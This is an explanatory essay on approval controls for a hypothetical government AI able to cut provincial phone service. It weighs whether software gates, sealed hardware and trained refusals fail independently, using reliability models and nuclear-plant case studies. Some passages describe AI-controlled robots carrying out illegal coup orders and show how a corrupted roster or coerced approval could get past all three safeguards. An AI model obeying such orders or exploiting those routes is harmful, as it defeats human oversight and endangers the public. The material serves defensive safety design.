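# Whether Stacking Software, Hardware and Trained Safeguards on Government AI Gives Independent Layers of Protection

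## The three layers and the claim that they protect independently

Under multi-party authorization, a command takes effect only after a set number of designated people approve it. Organizations used the two-person version, called the "two-person rule" or "dual authorization", long before AI, for nuclear release and large treasury payments among other things. NIST, the US standards agency, lists dual authorization in its catalogue of security controls for information systems, with further entries for deleting backups and wiping storage media. The control's guidance, which myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces, gives its purpose as reducing the risk from insiders and suggests rotating the duty so that two approvers have less chance to collude. SPARTA's *AC-3(2)*, an entry in a catalogue of spacecraft defenses, pairs the control with a rule that two authorized people be present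 whenever anyone has command-level access.

Suppose a hypothetical government agency has an AI system that can shut down mobile phone service across a province. Shutting down service is a high-consequence command, meaning an order that would do grave or irreversible harm if wrongly carried out. The agency's rule lets the system act only after two of three named officials (the director, the chief lawyer and the operations commander) approve. The agency could enforce this rule in the software that runs the AI, in the hardware underneath, in the model's own training, or in all three. There appears to be no published test of a system that enforces an approval rule in all three ways at once, though draft specifications and commercial products cover parts of such a system.

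### Why anyone would want such a rule for AI

Much of the interest in layering safeguards comes from worry about coups. A leader who wants to seize power by force needs soldiers, and soldiers can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove that obstacle. It calls AI systems "singularly loyal" when they obey one person or a small group, whatever the law says.

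Davidson and colleagues describe a military scenario that can begin without a conspiracy. Tension with a rival power rises, and officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, presses for the robots to obey his orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority when they conflict. As a result, the robots will sometimes carry out illegal orders, including orders that make a coup possible. The scenario assumes machines that can fully replace soldiers, which Davidson and colleagues placed in the future.

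The same report outlines a remedy. Orders to military AI should either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or require approval from several high-ranking ones, perhaps with a judicial veto. Larger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvers. Forethought's later *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends multi-party authorization for autonomous weapons, along with limits on how much force one person may command. It notes that South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. Automation removes this chance to refuse, and an approval rule would restore some of it.

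Forethought also points out that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that the government could rescind it at any time. That is one reason to build an approval rule into the systems themselves as well as into written policy.

### One command, three layers

Suppose a duty officer enters the order to cut phone service in the province, and the director approves it. The chief lawyer and the operations commander have not answered, so the order still needs one more approval.

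**The software gate** is code in the serving system, the software that runs the model and passes its outputs to the outside world. It blocks a command until the required approvals are present. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) describes in detail what such code could check. It is a vendor's draft, posted through the body that publishes internet standards, but it is not a standard.

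The scheme starts from a signature. In Schrock's *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (2026), each approver holds a cryptographic key and uses it to sign one exact action, which a short digital fingerprint of the command identifies. A signature for one province is therefore useless for another. The gate then works through a list of tests:

- Every signature is valid and refers to this command.
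- Every signer appears on the roster of eligible officials, in the right role.
- The signers are different people, and none of them is the person who entered the order.
- The signers use different keys. Without this test, one device enrolled under two names would count twice.
- There are enough signers, and their stated signing times fall within a set window, by default fifteen minutes.

If only the director has signed, the gate returns "not satisfied" and blocks the command. It does the same if a record is malformed or a condition is unfamiliar. Engineers call a gate "fail-closed" if it blocks whenever it can't confirm that the policy is satisfied. The system must also get its copy of the policy from an authenticated source separate from the bundle of approvals. Otherwise, a forger could supply signatures along with a policy that those signatures would satisfy.

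A satisfied gate shows that the command was signed with the right keys. Schrock states explicitly that it does not show that the signers understood the command or approved it voluntarily. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that sending every action to a human reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals, and advises pausing only high-risk actions. The agency's rule therefore covers the shutdown command but not routine work.

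**The hardware layer** consists of chips or devices that enforce the approval rule below the operating system, by holding keys or blocking unapproved software. In the example, the servers' security chips allow only approved serving software to start, so the servers will not run a copy of the gate that an intruder has stripped of its tests. The phone network's equipment accepts a shutdown order only if it is signed with a key held in a sealed module. The module checks the officials' approvals itself and does not sign if one is missing, so the equipment rejects the order even if a bug in the software gate has let it through.

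Commercial hardware of this sort does less so far. Claw Times reported in March 2026 that IBM, Auth0 (an identity company) and Yubico (a maker of hardware security keys) had presented a joint framework for approving the actions of AI agents. The hardware supplies evidence that a real person approved a specific action. Software still manages the agent's work and sends the request for approval.

**The trained disposition** is the model's trained tendency to refuse commands that lack proper approval. The model receives the order and whatever record of approvals the serving system places in its input, then produces either the steps that carry out the shutdown or a refusal. If only the director's name is on the record, a well-trained model refuses and cites the missing second approval. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers could similarly train models that do AI research to withhold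 help with research open to misuse until several people approve it.

This layer can detect different problems from the other two. The model responds to text and can't verify signatures unless the system gives it a separate tool. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems have less context than people and are easier to fool, because someone can feed them false information or train them further on false claims. But a model might refuse a plainly unlawful order even when its paperwork is perfect, which a signature check can't do.

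### The case that the protections multiply

The claim under test is that an attacker who wants the shutdown without a second approval must defeat three different kinds of safeguard, and that these work independently. If each layer stops most attempts, and getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next, very few attempts will get past all three.

The best argument for independence is that the layers fail in different ways. Software fails through programming errors and stolen passwords, which attackers can often exploit remotely. A sealed chip fails through a design flaw, or because somebody with the right equipment gets hold of it. Trained safeguards fail when a clever prompt or an unfamiliar situation gets the model to do something its training was supposed to prevent. A weakness in one layer does not obviously carry over to the others. For example, a persuasive prompt does not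 affect a signature check, and a bug in the software gate does not change what the model learned. Davidson and colleagues reason along these lines when they call for autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that is hard-coded, so that it does not depend on a neural network generalizing correctly from its training.

Some support comes from research on model training. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Almost all the failure conditions were shared among the three techniques that build on the same standard training process: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. Techniques that work on different principles overlapped less. One has two models argue in front of a human judge, and another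 edits a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judged that these two together would cover nearly every condition.

If a difference in method helps that much within model training, it is reasonable to infer that the much larger difference between training and hardware would help more. But Dung and Mai based their ratings on argument, without experiments of their own, and they call the analysis exploratory. All seven techniques also concern how the model is made, so they belong to the trained layer of an approval system, and the ratings don't directly cover gates or chips.

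### What defense in depth requires

Defense in depth is the use of several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. The idea is standard in nuclear engineering, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it in its 2022 glossary of safety and security terms. Under the safety definition, the levels of protection are consecutive and independent. Their "independent effectiveness" is a necessary element of defense in depth, so safeguards that depend on one another would not qualify.

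Common-cause failure, in which two or more safeguards fail because of one shared cause, defeats such a stack. The glossary's examples of causes include design deficiencies, manufacturing deficiencies and maintenance errors. It also defines a narrower category in which the components fail in the same manner. If code, silicon and learned behavior break in different ways, as the argument holds, failures in the narrower category are unlikely, but one cause could still reach all three layers and defeat each in a different way.

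Suppose, for example, that somebody alters the roster of officials so that an accomplice's key replaces the chief lawyer's. When the director and the accomplice sign, the software gate finds two valid signatures from people on the roster. If the hardware module relies on the same roster, it also accepts them and releases its own signature. The model then receives a complete record and complies. The attacker has passed all three layers without exploiting a bug in the gate, tampering with the chip or writing a clever prompt.

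Engineers have a partial answer, which the IAEA calls diversity. It means giving redundant systems different attributes, such as different working principles, design teams or manufacturers. The three layers have different working principles almost by definition. But in its glossary the IAEA says only that diversity reduces the possibility of common-cause failure, and the size of the reduction depends on what the systems still share. Dung and Mai observe that, in the extreme case, safeguards that always fail together protect no better than one alone.

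### Statistical independence and separate control

"Independent" has two meanings in this debate, and an argument for one of them easily passes for an argument for the other.

Two safeguards are statistically independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. This kind of independence concerns accidents, such as bugs, faulty parts and odd inputs. For example, the software gate and the hardware module are statistically independent if learning that the gate failed last night gives the agency's engineers no reason to revise their estimate of the chance that the module fails.

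Separate control means that no single person or body can change, disable or replace more than one layer. A system can have separate control without statistical independence, or the reverse. If three rival companies each built and ran one layer but all relied on the same flawed identity records, the layers would be separately controlled but not statistically independent. Alternatively, the layers might have no fault in common but all belong to one agency, whose head could order a new version of the gate, new keys for the module and a retrained model. The failure statistics would look excellent until the head gave that order.

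Accidents have to coincide by chance, whereas an adversary can look for the weakest route and take it. The IAEA glossary reflects this by giving defense in depth a second definition for security, as layers that an adversary must overcome or circumvent, and this definition does not mention independence. Gregoire argues in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that the physical barriers around a nuclear site are not independent, because each one helps to detect or delay an intruder, and detection and delay both need a response.

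The agency's three layers all depend on approvals from the same three officials. If a director bullies the operations commander into signing, the gate, the module and the model will all accept the approval, and an engineer who inspected them afterwards would find no malfunction.

The head of state in the Forethought scenario is also an insider. He has lawful authority over the people who buy and run the systems, and he may be able to have the systems retrained. Low and unrelated failure rates are a weak defense against someone in that position, so protection has to come mostly from separate control. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. They think some would survive, such as government oversight and terms of service that a company enforces by technical means, because no one party can remove those alone.

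## How the chance of joint failure is calculated

Suppose each of the agency's three layers lets through 10% of the improper commands that reach it, those without genuine approval from two officials. Nobody appears to have measured such a system, so this figure and the agency's other failure rates are invented for illustration. If the layers are statistically independent, the chance that all three fail is the product of their failure rates: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Of 1,000 improper shutdown orders, the software gate passes 100, the hardware module passes 10 of those, and the model carries out one.

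The hardware module, however, receives only the 100 orders that got past the gate, which are not a random sample of the 1,000. The chance that both fail always equals the gate's failure rate times the module's failure rate *given that the gate has failed*. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides on reliability engineering, call two items dependent when this conditional rate differs from the ordinary one. The product rule uses the ordinary rate, so its result is too low if the orders that get past the gate are also more likely than average to get past the module.

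Assuming that layers fail independently can make the calculated chance of joint failure far too low. Dung and Mai imagine ten AI safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated.

A layer adds nothing against an attack that it can't detect. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the product rule to guardrails around a language model, using rates they chose for illustration. The model refuses 60% of malicious instructions typed by a user, an input filter catches 70%, and an output filter catches 50%, so 6% get through (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). But all three layers miss every request that makes the system fetch a document the user isn't allowed to see, because none of them checks permissions.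 Adding permission checks on each document cuts the share of these requests that gets through to 2%.

A coerced approval is this kind of attack on the agency's three layers. Suppose one improper order in ten came with coerced approvals, and each layer stopped all the rest. Each layer would have a failure rate of 10%, as in the first example, but the joint failure rate would be 10% instead of 0.1%. The separate failure rates are the same in both cases, so the agency can't use them to tell which case it is in.

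### The beta-factor model

Engineers often correct the product rule with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures whose causes also disable its partners.

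Take β = 0.1 for the agency's layers. Each layer fails on 100 commands in every 1,000. Ten of those failures come from a shared cause and the other 90 from faults of the layer's own. The model assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer, so the same ten commands get through all three. The layers' own faults line up only by chance, with probability 0.09³. Adding the two routes gives

Q = βq + ((1 − β)q)³

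where q is the failure rate of each layer and Q is the chance that all three fail. With q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, Q is 0.01 + 0.000729, or about 1.07%. That is roughly ten times the answer from the product rule, even though nine-tenths of each layer's failures are still independent. (The sum slightly overcounts cases in which both routes occur at once, but at these sizes the error is negligible.)

Adding a fourth layer with the same q and β changes the exponent from three to four but doesn't change the first term. The table shows the result for several values of β when each layer fails 10% of the time.

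| β | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 1.08% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 1.81% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 0.3 | 3.49% | 3.03% | 3.00% |

When β = 0.1, adding a fourth layer lowers the chance of joint failure from 1.07% to 1.01%. If the layers were independent, it would cut that chance tenfold. Even a hundred more layers would not bring it below 1%. Keeping three layers and halving β to 0.05 lowers it much further, to 0.59%. Extra layers also block some legitimate commands. In the illustrative model of Darapaneni and colleagues, the input and output filters wrongly stop 4.9% of legitimate requests.

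Improving the existing layers can also reduce joint failure less than expected, for the same reason. If q is halved to 5% and β stays at 0.1, the formula gives about 0.51%, but this assumes that the improvement also halved the chance of the shared cause. If engineers instead fix bugs in the gate, the chip and the model but leave the roster of officials as easy to corrupt as before, the shared cause still occurs 1% of the time. β then rises to 0.2, and the chance of joint failure is still about 1.01%. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (Alotaibi, Fetais and Al-Kuwari, 2026) gives a similar warning about its own measure of dependence: holding it fixed while one layer changes is different from holding the shared feature fixed.

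### The floor under joint failure

If a single cause would defeat every layer, joint failure is at least as likely as that cause, because all the layers fail whenever it occurs. This holds regardless of the number or quality of the layers.

Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, applies the idea to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, whose beam and magnets store enough energy to wreck the machine. For two protective barriers, the chance that both fail is

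q_cc + (1 − q_cc)q₁q₂

where q_cc is the chance that a shared cause defeats both, and q₁ and q₂ are the barriers' failure rates when it is absent. Sakharov offers the formula as an illustration and points out that a fairly small q_cc can dominate when the barriers are good. For example, two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million if they were independent. A shared cause that strikes once in 10,000 demands makes joint failure about a hundred times more likely than that.

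The collider's operators can detect a developing fault from electrical measurements, the path of the beam or stray particles. These methods rest on different physics, but the systems that use them may all rely on the same equipment to dump the beam. Sakharov concludes that using different working principles can support independence but does not guarantee it, and that engineers have to check each complete path from detection to action.

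In *SAGE*, a proposed architecture for controlling high-risk AI systems, Eslamimehr (2026) proves a version for AI safeguards with any number of detectors. Suppose an event that degrades all the detectors together has probability at most γ (gamma), and the detectors are independent when that event doesn't occur. The chance that every detector misses is then at most γ + (1 − γ) times the product of their separate miss rates. Certifying from these assumptions that joint failure stays below a target therefore requires γ to be below that target.

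Suppose the agency's target is 0.1%. If γ is 1%, no improvement to the gate, module or model will let it certify the system. If γ is 0.05%, three layers that each fail 7.9% of the time are enough. Lowering γ therefore provides most of the achievable gain, and Eslamimehr uses this result to argue for different vendors, different training data and separate policy sources. Eslamimehr calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact". The paper's threat model excludes tampering during training and the manipulation of authorized people. Either could plausibly make the layers of a government system fail together, so an agency using the formula would itself have to include them in γ.

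Alotaibi and colleagues calculate the chance of joint failure for two kinds of encryption that differ about as much as two safeguards can. One relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are thought unable to solve, and the other on the physics of light. In one example, leaving aside shared causes, the first fails about once in 1,000 times and the second about once in a million. If they share no causes of failure, an attacker gets both keys about once in a billion times. A shared cause with a probability of one in a million raises that chance to about one in a million, which cancels nearly all of the gain.

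They also assume three shared causes of failure at once: common authentication keys, computers and operators. The chance of joint failure is then about one in 3,100. Separating the authentication keys removes the largest cause but lowers the chance only to about one in 13,000, because the shared operators then account for most of the remaining risk. Almost completely separating the computers and operators as well lowers it to about one in a billion. An agency that fixes only its worst shared dependency should expect a similarly modest improvement.

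All these formulas assume that a command must get past every layer. Some systems that combine quantum and mathematical encryption use only the mathematical kind when the quantum link goes down, and an attacker can take the link down on purpose. Alotaibi and colleagues also prove that such a system is no more secure than the mathematical layer alone. Likewise, if the agency let its gate release commands without the module's signature during an outage, anyone able to cause an outage could remove the hardware layer, and the calculation should leave that layer out.

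### Correlation and shared causes

Testers who don't know what the layers share can still record when they fail. Write 1 for each command on which a layer fails and 0 for each on which it holds, and compute the correlation ρ between two layers' records. A correlation of 0 means that the two are independent, and for layers with equal failure rates a correlation of 1 means that they always fail together. The chance that both fail is exactly

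P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The first term is the product rule. The square root is the two records' standard deviations multiplied together, and multiplying it by ρ gives the excess over the product.

For two layers that each fail 10% of the time, the square root is 0.09. With an illustrative correlation of 0.43, the chance that both fail is 0.01 + 0.0387 = 0.0487, or about 4.9%. When one layer has failed, the other fails 49% of the time, compared with 10% if the layers were independent. The second layer therefore only about halves the risk, even though many people would call 0.43 a moderate correlation.

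A correlation shows how often failures coincide, but not why. A single shared cause that defeats both layers on 4.6% of commands would produce a correlation of 0.43. The same correlation could arise without any faulty part if some commands tend to be hard for both layers to judge. Engineers can address a shared cause such as a corrupted roster by making the layers stop relying on it, but if the same commands are hard for both layers, they need a safeguard that has difficulty with different commands.

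A low correlation is not very reassuring either. In the beta-factor example, where a shared cause strikes 1% of the time, the correlation between any two layers is only about 0.09. A tester could easily dismiss that as noise, but the shared cause raises the chance that all three layers fail tenfold.

Correlations between pairs also do not determine how often all three layers fail together. Suppose three layers each fail on 1,000 of 10,000 improper commands, with a correlation of 0.43 between every pair. Each pair must then fail together on 487 commands. If these are the same 487 commands for every pair, the joint failure rate is 4.9%. If they are three separate sets of 487, and the remaining layer blocks each set, no command gets past all three. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* uses this fact to construct several failure models that agree on every pair of components, then compares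 how they behave for larger groups. Testing the gate with the module, the module with the model and the gate with the model would not answer the agency's main question, which requires testing all three at once.

The layers' failures can also be negatively correlated. Alotaibi and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose budget covers an attack on either layer but not both. Joint failure would then be rarer than the product rule predicts.

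### What the beta factor assumes, and the alpha-factor model

The beta-factor model makes two simplifying assumptions that fit the agency's stack badly. The first is that the components are identical. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a workaround for unlike components, using the geometric mean of their failure rates, but warn that the result may be unrealistic unless the rates are similar.

Multiplying β by the geometric mean of the layers' failure rates can give an impossible result. Suppose the model fails on one command in 10, the gate on one in 100 and the sealed module on one in 10,000. The geometric mean of these rates is about 0.46%, so with β = 0.1 the shared cause would defeat all three layers on 0.046% of commands. But the module fails on only 0.01% of commands from all causes combined.

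The second assumption is that a shared cause always takes out everything. Experience in industry shows many cases in which a shared cause disables some components and spares others, and Rausand and Lundteigen note that the model can then be too pessimistic. The alpha-factor model relaxes this assumption. It sorts failure events by how many components each one defeats. For three layers, α₁ is the share of events that defeat exactly one layer, α₂ the share that defeat two and α₃ the share that defeat all three, so the alphas add up to 1. The chance of an event that defeats all three is

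Q₃ = 3α₃q / (α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃)

The denominator is the average number of layers that an event defeats. Dividing the layers' combined failure rate, 3q, by that average gives the rate of events. Multiplying this rate by α₃ gives the rate of events that defeat the whole stack.

Suppose the agency's engineers trace 283 separate causes of failure over 1,000 improper commands. Of these, 270 defeat one layer (90 for each), nine defeat two (three for each pair) and four defeat all three. Each layer fails about 100 times, and ten of those failures come from shared causes, so the beta factor is still 0.1. The alphas are about 0.954, 0.032 and 0.014, and Q₃ is 0.4%. Including cases where separate causes coincide raises the chance that all three layers fail to about 0.56%, roughly half the beta-factor model's figure.

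The usual form of the alpha-factor model still assumes that every pair of layers is equally likely to fail together. The agency has reason to expect its gate and module to fail together more often than either fails with the AI model, because the gate and module both use the same roster and check the same signatures, while the AI model reads text. A fully general calculation needs a separate probability for each of the seven combinations in which at least one layer fails.

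### Why nobody can yet fill in the numbers

No published data appear to exist for estimating β or the alphas for a stack of software, hardware and trained safeguards. When Dung and Mai compared AI safety techniques in 2025, they knew of no earlier study dedicated to the failures such techniques share.

Nuclear engineers estimate these parameters from decades of pooled plant records, which is possible because plants contain many similar pumps and valves. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, notes that the components in a common-cause group are usually similar in respects such as function, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. The software, hardware and trained safeguards on a government AI system differ in most of these respects, and few if any similar installations exist from which to pool records. The system also changes with each software update or round of retraining, so older records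 describe a version no longer in use.

Industries that lack enough data choose β by expert judgment or with a checklist. The IEC 61508 checklist has 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, staff training and environmental testing, and it produces values between 1% and 10% for sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that its scores seem somewhat arbitrary and come without explanation. An older checklist by Humphreys produces values from 0.1% to 30%. For the agency, raising β from 1% to 10% would raise the joint failure rate from 0.20% to 1.07%. A checklist for industrial equipment also may not apply to a language model at all.

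The agency could try to measure joint failure directly. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts and none gets through, they can be 95% confident that the joint failure rate is below about 0.1%. But repeated attempts on one installation are not independent tests of a cause that the layers share. If nobody has corrupted the roster in the week of the tests, the roster is sound for all 3,000 attempts, so the testers have in effect sampled that cause once. Such testing also cannot reveal how likely the agency's head is to replace all three layers.

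Partial measurements can also mislead. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which proposes a layered design for AI agents, computes several lower bounds on a system's safety. One rises from 0.785 to 0.860 as the rate at which pairs of layers fail together increases from 0.5% to 3%. This bound makes the system look safer while its true risk increases, because a shared backbone can bring down all three layers at once. The paper advises against using the bound to certify a system for deployment until researchers can estimate how likely each layer is to fail given the state of the others.

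Without such estimates, the agency can still set upper and lower limits on the chance of joint failure. Eslamimehr proves that joint failure is never more likely than failure of the best single layer, however dependent the layers are. For three layers that each fail 10% of the time, the chance of joint failure is therefore between zero and 10%. Finding a shared cause raises the lower limit. If the agency learns that somebody could corrupt the roster on one improper command in 200, the chance of joint failure is at least 0.5%, however well each layer performs in its own tests.

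## How nuclear and aviation engineers search for shared causes

An agency can look for causes that would defeat several of its layers together, even without failure rates. Nuclear and aviation engineers have done this for decades because both industries rely on duplicated equipment and have seen a single event disable every copy.

### Levels of protection at a nuclear plant

The IAEA arranges a nuclear plant's defenses in five levels. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, summarizes them, and slightly expanded they are:

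1. Careful design and operation prevent departures from normal running.
2. Control systems detect the departures that happen anyway and correct them.
3. Safety systems such as emergency cooling, along with set procedures, keep an accident from damaging the reactor core.
4. If core damage occurs, further equipment and procedures limit the consequences, mainly by keeping radioactive material inside the containment building.
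5. Emergency measures outside the plant, such as evacuation, limit the harm from any release.

Each level of defence in depth acts when the one before it fails. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) calls for levels to be independent "to the extent reasonably practicable", especially levels 3 and 4. Complete independence is hardly possible on one site because the same operators and buildings serve several levels.

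The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) warns that small modular reactors, a newer type of plant, may be more prone to common-cause failure because several reactors on one site can share a control room or a reactor pool. An emergency zone sized for an accident at one reactor could be too small if a shared cause damages two.

Engineers check a plant's levels by drawing what the IAEA calls objective trees. For each level, they list the safety functions the plant must maintain, the challenges that could interrupt each function, and the mechanisms that could produce each challenge. Under each mechanism, they list the provisions that prevent it, which include staffing, training and procedures as well as equipment. A mechanism with no provision under it is a gap. If the same provision appears under two levels, both levels depend on it.

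The hypothetical agency's stack covers less than the five levels do. Its gate, module and model all act before the shutdown order goes out, so all three are preventive. A counterpart to levels 4 and 5 would be a way for the phone company to restore service after a wrongful order got through.

### Finding what components share

Within a level, plants duplicate the important equipment. A US reactor typically has at least two emergency diesel generators to power its safety systems if the grid fails. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains that two generators fail together when a root cause coincides with a coupling factor, a shared feature that lets the cause affect both. The root cause could be a badly written maintenance procedure, and the coupling factor would be that mechanics follow it on both generators.

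The NRC sorts coupling factors under five headings:

- hardware quality, such as manufacturing and installation
- design, including parts and the way a system is laid out
- maintenance, including its schedule, procedures and staff
- operation, including its procedures and staff
- environment, inside or outside the equipment

Analysts use these features to group components that a single cause could plausibly disable, then estimate the chance that the components in each group will fail together.

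Engineers have to judge whether two machines are different enough to go in separate groups. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* notes that machines from different manufacturers may have the same design. If a plant has emergency generators of two makes, the NRC generally keeps them in one group, since they probably still share an environment and maintenance practices. Some plants also have an extra generator for a total blackout, which gets a separate group only if it differs enough from the others to need its own reliability data. The NRC acknowledges that this separation is somewhat optimistic, because the extra generator may have the same mechanics as the rest.

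Backup systems with different designs can still fail in the same way if they have a part in common. One plant had some backup water pumps that ran on electric motors and others that ran on steam turbines, so a loss of electricity would not stop them all. But in 1998 the packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft, failed on pumps of both types.

One cause can also produce different faults. The NRC gives the example of a plant with poor control over its procedures. A mechanic sets the limit switch wrongly on one motor-operated valve, and the valve fails. The same weakness might lead a mechanic to install the packing wrongly on a second valve. An inspector who checks only the second valve's limit switch will find nothing wrong, although that valve may be about to fail for the same reason. The NRC therefore prefers to describe the deficiency as a problem with the process. If a page is missing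 from an emergency manual, the NRC expects the plant to replace the page and also review how it controls all its procedures.

Plant operators often dispute such findings. They test the second component after the first has failed, or show that its parts are different, and argue that the failure was a one-off. In its risk assessments, the NRC doesn't accept a passed test as proof that there was no shared cause. It assesses what could have happened, and if it treated every success as certain, any incident that did not damage the core would have a calculated risk of zero. By the same reasoning, if the agency using the AI traced a bug in its software gate to hurried code reviews, a successful test of the hardware module would not rule out the same problem there.

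### From event records to estimates

Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures at US plants for the NRC. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, give the four conditions for including an event:

- At least two components in the same system at the same plant failed or deteriorated.
- They did so close enough together to put the system's task in doubt.
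- They had a single shared cause and a coupling factor.
- The trouble did not come from equipment outside the components' defined boundary.

The last condition excludes failures that the plant's risk model already covers separately, such as the loss of a power supply that feeds both components.

Analysts then score how badly each component deteriorated, how close together the failures came, and how confident they are that the cause was shared. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) gives these scores for diesel generators. The database has three shared-cause events from 2006 to 2020 in which generators failed to keep running. In 2008, one generator in a group of five failed after inadequate maintenance, and the analysts scored the other four as 10% degraded. In 2012, both generators in a group of two failed. In 2014, a manufacturing error caused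 two generators in a group of three to fail.

The method treats 10% degradation as a 10% chance of failure. For the 2008 event, the chance that only one generator would have failed is therefore 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The chance of exactly two failures is about 29%, and the chance of three or more is about 5%.

To apply these events to a plant with two generators, the analysts calculate the chance that two generators picked at random from each group would both have failed. The 2012 event counts as one double failure, the 2014 event as a third of one and the 2008 event as 0.046 of one, which adds up to 1.38. Ma and Kvarfordt compare this total with about 110 single-generator failures, scaled in a similar way.

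Three events are very few, so they also include a starting estimate from shared-cause events in all types of component between 1997 and 2015. It has the weight of another 0.47 double failures among 22.9 failures. The share of failure events that disable both generators, α₂ in the alpha-factor model, is then

α₂ = (1.38 + 0.47) / (111.5 + 22.9) ≈ 1.4%

The two periods overlap, so an event from 2006 to 2015 can influence both parts of the estimate.

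The table shows, for three kinds of generator failure, the percentage of failure events that disable every generator in the group. The percentages come from the 2006–2020 data.

| Kind of failure | Shared-cause events on record | Group of two | Group of three | Group of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to start | 1 | 0.83% | 0.27% | 0.12% |
| Fails to take up its load | 2 | 0.56% | 0.14% | 0.08% |
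| Fails to keep running | 3 | 1.38% | 0.35% | 0.15% |

Even these small percentages matter when the equipment is reliable. Degonish uses 0.118% as a representative chance that a generator fails to keep running. If two generators failed independently, both would fail about 1.4 times in a million. Degonish puts the chance that a shared cause disables both at about 11 in a million, roughly eight times as high.

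All these figures are uncertain. Ma and Kvarfordt's 90% interval for a pair that fails to keep running extends from 0.22% to 3.3%. The test schedule also affects the estimates. US plants test their generators one at a time, and either test can reveal a cause that has disabled both. The records may therefore show a higher ratio of shared to single failures than they would if plants tested both generators at once. Degonish finds that the estimate for the same pair ranges from 0.57% to 1.6%, depending on the schedule the analyst assumes.

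Generators are less likely to fail together than some other equipment, such as the large screens that filter debris out of the water a plant draws in for cooling. When extreme conditions clog these screens, about 15% of failure events in a group of two disable both, because neighboring screens face the same water and debris.

Across all recorded events, design was the most common coupling factor, followed by maintenance and then environment. Environment was the most common factor among the events from 2006 to 2020 in which every component in the group failed completely. Analysts also recorded which defense might have prevented each event. They listed changes to maintenance programs most often, and greater equipment diversity ranked fourth.

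As the industry has improved, the number of events added to the database has fallen from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, expect meaningful estimates to become harder to produce as events become rarer. They recommend replacing the general starting estimate with one for each type of component. With the same 2006–2020 data, this change lowers the estimates for pumps, generators and miscellaneous components by 10% to 70%, so the table probably overstates the danger for generators. The next update will use data from 2011 to 2025.

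### Fukushima Daiichi

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the power grid. The plant's emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site. It was much higher than the plant's designers had allowed for.

The plant had 13 emergency generators for six reactors, and after the flood only one could supply power. One of the other 12 was already out of service for maintenance. Most of the generators stood in basements and relied on seawater pumps on the shore for cooling. The water reached many of the generators directly and wrecked the pumps.

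Three of the 13 generators were air-cooled and could run without the pumps. The two that served Units 2 and 4 stood at ground level in a separate building and largely escaped damage. But their switchgear, which passes their power to the plant, was in the basement, and the flood ruined it. The third, at Unit 6, stood on higher ground, and its switchgear stayed dry. Operators used that generator to supply Unit 5 as well and brought both reactors to a safe shutdown, while the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

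The air-cooled generators were an attempt at diversity, and they removed the dependence on seawater pumps. But two of the three became useless because of another shared feature, the low position of the switchgear. An engineer who had compared only the generators would have missed this shared weakness.

The event databases are also a poor guide to this kind of disaster. The NRC's review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 found only ten that affected similar components at more than one reactor on a site. In one of the ten, in 2003, extreme environmental conditions disabled generators and water strainers at two reactors. The NRC leaves that event out of its parameter estimates because those conditions caused it. The percentages in the table don't include floods and other extreme hazards, which engineers have to analyze separately.

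### Diversity in digital safety systems

Running a second copy of a program gives no protection against its faults, because both copies contain the same ones and will make the same mistake when they receive the same input. Pumps mostly do not have this problem, because two pumps of the same design wear differently.

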